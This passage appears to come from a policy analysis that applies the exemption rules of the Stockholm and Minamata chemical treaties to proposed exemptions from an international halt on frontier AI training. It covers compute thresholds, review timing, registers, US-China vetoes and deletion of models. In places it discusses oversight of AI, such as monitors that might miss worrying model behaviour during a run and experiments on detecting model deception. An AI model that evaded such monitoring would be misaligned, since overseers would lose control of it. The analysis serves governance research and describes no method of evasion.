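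Researchers could still use KwaZulu-Natal's records from 2000 to help measure DDT's own effect. At least 40% of homesteads in the area had Western-style buildings, which crews continued to spray with pyrethroids while they used DDT in traditional ones. Researchers could compare infections in the two groups before the new drug arrived in January 2001. They would have to allow for differences in income, for how easily mosquitoes enter each kind of house, and for the protection that DDT in one home gives the neighbours.

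The effect of having no end date is the hardest to isolate, because nearly every country with malaria has been under the same rule since it joined the treaty. The dicofol exemption, which had a five-year limit, is a weak comparison because India could continue the production it covered under a separate permission.

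## What these rules imply for exemptions from a halt on AI training

Published proposals for a halt on frontier AI training allow some exemptions but include few rules for ending them. Expiry by default would suit training exemptions, but the five-year periods in the chemicals treaties would be far too long. Under those treaties, a party also faces few requirements when it registers for an exemption, and its case is examined only if it requests an extension. AI training exemptions would need strict examination before training starts, because a run can finish in weeks and produce a model that remains after the exemption expires.

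### What the proposals say about permitted training

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research organisation that warns AI could cause human extinction, published a full draft treaty in late 2025. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, propose a coalition led by the United States and China. It would limit training by the number of floating-point operations (FLOP), the basic arithmetic steps a chip performs:

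- Up to 10²² FLOP, a developer needs no approval.
- Between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP, the coalition has to approve the run and monitors it.
- Above 10²⁴ FLOP, the draft bans training. For further training of an existing model, the ban starts at 10²³ FLOP.

MIRI's *Summary* (2026) gives the same thresholds. They are low by current standards, since developers had trained 50 to 100 models with more than 10²⁴ FLOP by mid-2025.

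Article IV of the draft allows exceptions for safety evaluations, self-driving vehicles, medical technology and other activities that the head of the coalition's technical body considers safe. An exception can permit a run above 10²⁴ FLOP under supervision. The United States and China, the first members of the coalition's Executive Council, could each veto it. On a literal reading, inspectors from both countries would also have to approve the run in writing before it started.

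The draft sets no time limit for these exceptions and no procedure for renewing them. An exception for a single training run would end with the run, but one for an activity such as training medical systems would presumably continue until someone acted to end it, as an acceptable purpose does under Stockholm.

MIRI's draft applies expiry by default to emergency restrictions rather than exemptions. The head of the technical body can lower a training threshold immediately if waiting would be a security risk. The change lapses after 30 days unless the Executive Council approves it, so either the United States or China could restore the higher threshold by withholding its consent.

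The draft agreement itself has no end date. The parties would hold a review conference every three years, and a party could leave with 12 months' notice. As with DDT, a review would have no automatic consequence.

Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, discusses ending the halt rather than granting exemptions from it. He recommends a five-year agreement, during which a new organisation would propose conditions for relaxing the limits. If the parties could not agree on those conditions, they could extend the agreement by two years or let it end. A party could withdraw in extraordinary circumstances with four months' notice.

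When a Stockholm exemption lapses, the ban applies in full, whereas training above the limit becomes legal when Finke's agreement lapses. A country that wants to resume such training therefore only has to refuse an extension. Finke rates a fixed time limit as easy to verify but a poor measure of whether the risk has fallen. Developers who expect the limit to end could also spend its last years preparing for a rapid expansion.

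Other proposals from 2026 are more specific about which activities to allow. *The Closing Window* (2026) builds on MIRI's draft and would let people keep running existing models, on the grounds that these are not catastrophically dangerous. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) compares six ways to slow an AI company. One is to pause research into new capabilities and use the freed computing power for safety research.

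The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* proposes rules for American companies. One would require them to use a minimum share of their computing power for safety research, starting at perhaps 5% and rising to perhaps 25%. Another would bar companies from using their newest models for AI research. The project would like exceptions to that rule for testing, safety research and monitoring, but would drop the exceptions if companies could easily abuse them.

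Researchers looking for precedents have mostly turned to other treaties. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) lists arms control agreements, civil aviation, the UN climate panel and the physics laboratory CERN among the models they have used. Finke's survey ranges from the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 to the Montreal Protocol on ozone, but does not include Stockholm or Minamata. Nobody seems to have published a comparison between those two treaties' exemptions and AI training. The example that follows is therefore an inference from how the treaties work, and its training run and dates are hypothetical.

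### A safety run under three sets of rules

Suppose a halt with MIRI's thresholds takes effect at the start of 2028. A government institute wants to train a model with 10²⁵ FLOP, ten times the limit, to test whether its methods for detecting deception still work on a more capable model. Scher and colleagues estimate that 16 H100s, a common type of AI chip, take about a week to perform 10²² FLOP. At that rate, 1,600 chips would finish the institute's run in ten weeks.

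Suppose also that the parties to the halt meet every second April from 2028 and decide by consensus. The table shows what would happen if they copied the rules for ordinary Stockholm exemptions, for Minamata exemptions or for DDT.

| Date | Stockholm's rules | Minamata's rules | DDT's rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start of 2028 | The government notifies the secretariat. If it does nothing, the run is illegal, but it can register later. | The government registers as it joins and explains its need. If it does nothing, it loses the chance. | The government notifies the secretariat. If it does nothing, the run is illegal, but it can register in any later year. |
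| April 2030 | Nobody has to act. | Nobody has to act. | The parties review whether anyone still needs the exemption. If they reach no conclusion, it continues. |
| April 2031 | The government must request an extension. If it doesn't, the exemption will lapse. | Nobody has to act yet. | Nobody has to act. |
| February 2032 | The parties are already studying the request. | The government must request an extension, preferably four months earlier. If it doesn't, the exemption will probably lapse. | Nobody has to act. |
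| April 2032 | The parties must agree to an extension. If one objects, the exemption will lapse. | The parties must agree to an extension. If one objects, the exemption will lapse. | The parties review the need again. If they reach no conclusion, the exemption continues. |
| End of 2032 | The exemption lapses unless the parties have extended it. | The exemption lapses unless the parties have extended it. | The exemption continues. |
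| End of 2037 | A five-year extension ends, but the government can have asked for another. | The exemption ends for good. | The exemption continues until the parties amend the treaty. |

If the institute starts training in January 2028, it will finish in March, before the parties hold their first meeting. None of the three sets of rules would require anyone to examine its reasons before then. Minamata's rules would require the institute to explain its reasons, but nobody could reject the explanation. The later dates all concern whether the institute may train more models.

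Chemical exemptions normally cover a use, such as firefighting foam, without limiting the quantity. An AI training exemption written the same way would let the institute complete about 26 ten-week training runs on the same 1,600 chips before the end of 2032, without further permission under any of the three sets of rules.

A training exemption should therefore cover one named run, with a maximum amount of computation, a stated purpose and a short period in which to start. The institute would have to apply again for each new run. It might still need an extension if chips failed or the run took longer than planned, but the extension would last only weeks.

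The choice between Stockholm's and Minamata's rules would then matter mainly for long programmes. A medical developer that retrains a model every year might hold a standing exemption, and Minamata's rules would at least set a final date for that exemption. Stockholm's rules for DDT would let the programme continue as long as one party blocked a decision to end it.

### How much more a fixed allowance can do

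Limits on computation weaken over time because researchers find ways to train equally capable models with less of it. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) estimated that this algorithmic efficiency improves about sixfold a year. If the rate stays constant, a given amount of computation will achieve after two years what would have taken 6 × 6 = 36 times as much with the original methods, and after five years what would have taken 6⁵ = 7,776 times as much. These multiples measure savings in computation, not increases in a model's capability.

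A constant rate is a strong assumption. Scher and colleagues used an earlier estimate of a factor of 3 a year, and they warn that single inventions can bring sudden jumps. Progress could speed up if AI systems do more of the research. It could also slow under a halt, because MIRI's draft bans research into more efficient training. The last column below shows the effect if such a ban cut the gain to an illustrative factor of 1.5 a year.

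| Time since the exemption began | Sixfold a year | Threefold a year | 1.5 times a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 6 | 3 | 1.5 |
| 2 years | 36 | 9 | 2.3 |
| 3 years | 216 | 27 | 3.4 |
| 5 years | 7,776 | 243 | 7.6 |
| 10 years | About 60 million | 59,049 | 58 |

The three-year row covers both the longest interval the Stockholm Convention allows between DDT reviews and the interval between review conferences in MIRI's draft. Scher and colleagues chose three years because AI changes quickly, and they acknowledge that the period may have to be shorter. At the sixfold rate, the parties would have to review an allowance every 15 months to keep its effect from growing more than tenfold between reviews, and about every four and a half months to keep it from doubling. A conference that meets every two years can't review allowances that often, so a permanent technical body would have to.

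Stockholm's procedure would also leave the parties with outdated information. In the example, the institute would have to describe its needs in April 2031 for an exemption that ends 20 months later. Training methods could become about 20 times as efficient in that time.

A long exemption would reward the institute for waiting. If it postponed its run from 2028 to the start of 2032, its 10²⁵ FLOP could do what would have taken about 1.3 × 10²⁸ FLOP in 2028, making the experiment far more powerful than the one the parties approved. Requiring the run to start within a few months of approval would prevent most of this increase.

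The institute might eventually need no exemption. At the sixfold rate, after 15 months it could match the planned model with 10²⁴ FLOP, which is within the limit. By late 2031, a year before its Stockholm exemption expired, it would need only 10²² FLOP and could train the model without telling anyone. Strict rules for exemptions would then achieve little, unless the parties also restricted research into new methods or lowered the thresholds.

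The parties could make the allowance shrink automatically, for example to a sixth of its previous size each year, unless they decided otherwise. If efficiency improved more slowly than that, the rule would be too strict and some safety researchers would lose access to the computing power they needed. A rule that was too strict would be easier to correct than one that was too lenient, because the researchers could show what they could no longer do and ask for a larger allowance.

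### Expiry and the number of extensions

Expiry by default suits AI training exemptions because it does not rely on someone noticing a problem in time. In MIRI's draft, the technical body can order a pause if monitoring shows worrying capabilities or behaviour, but the run continues if the monitors miss the signs or disagree about what they mean.

The parties could reverse this default during the run. The institute would stop training after each tenth of the computation, about once a week, and resume only when inspectors had tested the partly trained model and signed a form. Each stop would leave expensive chips idle, and a hostile inspector could delay the work for political reasons. Losing a few days still seems acceptable for a run at ten times the legal limit.

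A limit on the number of extensions matters less, because even Minamata's ten-year maximum is far too long at the sixfold rate. A cap on total computation would be a tighter constraint. If the institute's first attempt failed halfway through, the institute could use the remaining 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP but would have to make a new case for any more.

Stockholm's rule that closes an exemption to new registrations once nobody holds it would be easy to copy. If developers stopped needing large training runs for self-driving vehicles, that exemption would close before someone found a new use for it. For this to work, MIRI's draft would need a narrower list of exemptions, because the category "other activities deemed safe" can never fall out of use.

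This rule could block safety research that later proves important, because nobody can predict which experiments will matter in five years. Governments might also register for exemptions they do not need, just to keep a category open, much as Zambia registered for an endosulfan exemption as a precaution. The parties could reduce both problems by letting a closed category reopen after a technical review.

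### What the applicant would have to prove

Letting a party register an exemption without proving that it needs one is a tolerable risk with a chemical, because each extra year adds a limited amount of pollution. With a training run, most of the danger may come from creating the model at all. An institute seeking an exemption should therefore have to convince the parties that it needs the run before starting it, and the run should remain illegal if they are not convinced.

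For chemicals, the main question is usually whether an alternative exists. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) credits the success of the Montreal Protocol partly to alternative technologies that governments could identify. Frontier AI as a whole has no obvious substitute, which is a problem for any halt. *International governance of advancing artificial intelligence* finds no clear example of major powers restricting a powerful military technology that had no ready substitute.

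For a single safety experiment, the question is easier to answer. The institute could study a model that already exists, train a smaller one, or give an existing model up to 10²³ FLOP of further training. The institute should have to show why none of these would work. Dozens of models have already been trained with more than 10²⁴ FLOP, so many applicants would probably find this difficult.

The institute's best answer would be that some problems appear only in more capable models. Scher and colleagues agree that the hardest alignment problems, those of making an AI system reliably pursue what people intend, are likely to appear only at advanced capability levels. They add that humanity might not recover from a failure at that stage. A training run with a stronger scientific case is therefore also likely to produce a more dangerous model, so the institute would have to show both that it needs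 the run and that it could contain the model.

The parties would have to define "no alternative" in advance to avoid a dispute like the one over mercury-free catalysts for vinyl chloride. If the institute has to prove that there is no alternative, though, the training run at least could not start during a dispute over whether existing models are good enough.

### Who would review the case

Technical experts would need to review a training exemption before it is first approved and, unlike with a Stockholm exemption, before any extension, because diplomats can't judge from a description whether a training run is safety research. The AI Futures Project expects that most research will mix safety and capability work and that regulators will find the two hard to separate. For example, a better method for understanding a model may also help its developer improve it.

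The project proposes requiring companies to publish the code and results of their safety research. A company would then gain little by using that work to improve its products, because its competitors would gain too. Auditors could let it withhold sensitive details such as the design of the model. Publication might work under an American rule that allows capability research to continue, but it conflicts with a halt. MIRI's draft forbids parties to share prohibited research, and published methods could help a government outside the agreement. Under a halt, companies would need to show the work to auditors without publishing it.

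Reviewers also depend on what applicants tell them, which can be wrong, as the airline industry's assurances about UV-328 were. Reviewers of AI training exemptions could reduce this risk by inspecting the training code, data and chip records themselves. MIRI's draft permits such inspections for monitored runs.

Even good reviewers could not predict how much the institute would learn. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* models a regulator that has to commit before it knows how productive safety research is. The parties could therefore approve a small run first, and a larger one only if the results justified it. This would take longer, but they could base the larger decision on evidence from the applicant's own work.

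Finke warns that governments may not accept an expert council's judgement of the overall risk, since they could weigh unemployment or military danger differently. They would find it easier to hand the council narrower questions, such as whether an existing model could replace the proposed one. The parties would still decide whether the benefit was worth the risk.

### How much a register could reveal

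Without a public register like those for chemicals, researchers and smaller countries would have to trust the governments that approved the runs.

However, a full public record would reveal too much. The location of the chips could help a saboteur, and the training method could help a competitor or a state outside the agreement. One version of MIRI's draft treaty, *Article IV* on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, keeps declared training runs confidential unless they violate the treaty. In the version by Scher and colleagues, the technical body gives its information to the United States and China.

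A register of exemptions could have a public and a confidential part. The public part would show each exemption's country, general purpose, maximum computation, dates and number of extensions. The confidential part, held by inspectors and reviewers, would contain the code, data and location. The public could then see whether a temporary exemption had become permanent, but could not check the justification. Some military-linked runs would be hard to list even in this form, and a government might refuse to apply if an entry revealed that the programme existed.

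The public part should also say what happened to the model, which would avoid the Stockholm register's lack of information about use after expiry.

### When a rival has to agree

Because extensions under the chemicals treaties require consensus, any party can block one, but most have little to gain from blocking another party's request. No government would have gained a military advantage by refusing Korea more time for its firefighting foam, whereas refusing a rival's request to train a frontier model could bring one.

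MIRI's draft gives the two leading AI countries, the United States and China, a veto over exemptions. China could veto an American exemption because the training run looked dangerous, because it might widen the American lead, or because China wanted something else in return for its consent. The United States could do the same to China. Other governments might not be able to tell the real reason.

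The two countries might also agree too easily, each accepting the other's exemptions in return for its own. No third country would have a vote, and an Executive Council of two would have no equivalent of the African Group, whose objections at Minamata's sixth COP probably helped to narrow Bangladesh's request.

*AI 2040*, the AI Futures Project's plan for a slowdown agreed between the United States and China, leaves such disputes to negotiation. In one scenario, American regulators want to ban a promising Chinese training method, and the two presidents bargain and threaten until they agree. The critique *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* objects that governments would hesitate to sign an agreement with no procedure for settling disputes, and doubts that either country would let others cast the deciding vote. A reply defending the plan accepts that a better procedure would help, but maintains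 that even a loose agreement would be better than none.

One alternative would let the technical body's decision stand unless both countries objected. Neither country could then block the other's exemption on its own, and an exemption that the technical body had refused to renew would still lapse. But each government would have to trust an international body to approve a rival's most sensitive training run, and each would try to influence who worked there. The two countries might accept this arrangement for small safety runs but not for the largest ones.

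### The model that remains

Stocks of a chemical can outlast its exemption, as happened with firefighting foam in Korea. But foam is bulky, people use it up, and an inspector can count the tanks, whereas a trained model is a set of files that people can copy and use any number of times.

MIRI's draft and the plan in *The Closing Window* both allow the use of existing models, on the grounds that today's models are not catastrophically dangerous. That might not be true of a model trained under an exemption at ten times the limit. Scher and colleagues make the general point that once a model can cause a catastrophe through ordinary use, governments have to control its use as well as its training.

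The institute's model would therefore need its own expiry date. The exemption could allow researchers to run the model only on monitored chips, for the experiments they had described, and require them to delete it or lock it away on a fixed date. Access would end on that date unless the parties extended it. They could do so without allowing any more training, so that researchers could finish a useful study.

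Deletion is hard to prove because inspectors who watch the institute erase the copies they know about still can't show that nobody made another. MIRI's draft adds to the problem by letting the technical body request copies of monitored models, including the final version. Those copies would need the same expiry date and security as the institute's own.

An expiry date protects people less when the exemption is for AI training than when it is for a chemical, because ending the institute's permission does not remove a copy of the model that a thief has already made. This is the main reason to apply the strictest test before the training run, when a refusal still prevents the model from existing.

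### Strict expiry or flexible renewal

The argument for strict expiry is that wrongly granting an extension could do far more harm than wrongly refusing one. An institute that is wrongly refused loses time and can apply again with better evidence, but one that wrongly receives an extension may create a model that nobody can control or recall. Scher and colleagues want an agreement strong enough to prevent superintelligence from being built even once, and a series of generous extensions would fit that aim poorly.

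Strict dates also make it harder for a temporary permission to become permanent. Companies would have good reason to describe capability research as safety research, and each extension would give them more staff, chips and political support to seek the next one. Parties to the Stockholm Convention have allowed some military uses of medium-chain chlorinated paraffins until 2041 or later, and a defence ministry would probably press at least as hard for an exemption for an AI model.

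The best argument for flexible renewal is that ending the halt may depend on exempted research. MIRI's possible conditions for lifting the restrictions include a research field that has been solving alignment problems for years. If some of that work requires large models, an exemption that expires halfway through an experiment could prolong the halt. Governments that saw no prospect of the halt ending would become less willing to comply.

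Scher and colleagues would probably answer that the halt should last as long as the research needs, possibly decades, and that early powerful models are too dangerous to rely on for help. This disagreement depends on how much safety researchers can learn from smaller models, which nobody knows yet. That is a reason to allow renewal, but only for an institute that can show what it learned from its last run.

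The other argument for flexibility is that it could increase participation. Exemptions made it easier for governments to join the Stockholm Convention, and a government with a large AI programme might demand similar terms before it accepted a halt. Support for slowing down grew in 2026. In July, Fortune (2026) reported that senior figures from Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and Google DeepMind had signed a statement asking the US government to help build the tools for a slowdown. But in September, Huamani and Chan (2026) reported in *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* that competition with China, the companies' pursuit of profit and opposition from President Trump were obstacles.

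Generous exemptions would not necessarily persuade both the United States and China to join a halt. Friedman argues in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* that Washington would find it hard to accept terms that let China catch up, and that Beijing would see terms that preserved the American lead as containment. An exemption that helps one country stay ahead could therefore persuade that country to join and the other to stay out. Exemptions for small, closely supervised safety runs would be less divisive than exemptions for large runs with commercial or military value.

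A member might also leave after a refusal. Under MIRI's draft, a departing country would have to give up or disable its large chip clusters during the 12-month notice period. If it then tried to build superintelligence, other countries could respond with sabotage or, as a last resort, military force. These terms would discourage a government from leaving over one failed request, but they might also discourage it from joining. Under Finke's terms, a country could leave much more easily, with four months' notice, if it could point to extraordinary events.

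The chemicals treaties provide little evidence on whether a government would leave an agreement to halt AI training if it lost its exemption. A government that lost an exemption for a pesticide or a fluorescent lamp had to find another product, which is rarely a good enough reason to leave a treaty. Losing a training exemption could mean falling behind a military rival, which would be a stronger reason to leave.

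Strict expiry for each run, with a right to apply again, seems the better choice if the parties can decide quickly. A refusal would then end one experiment without closing off the research. Stockholm's procedure, with its twelve-month deadline for requests, would be too slow. A government could give notice and leave Finke's agreement in four months.
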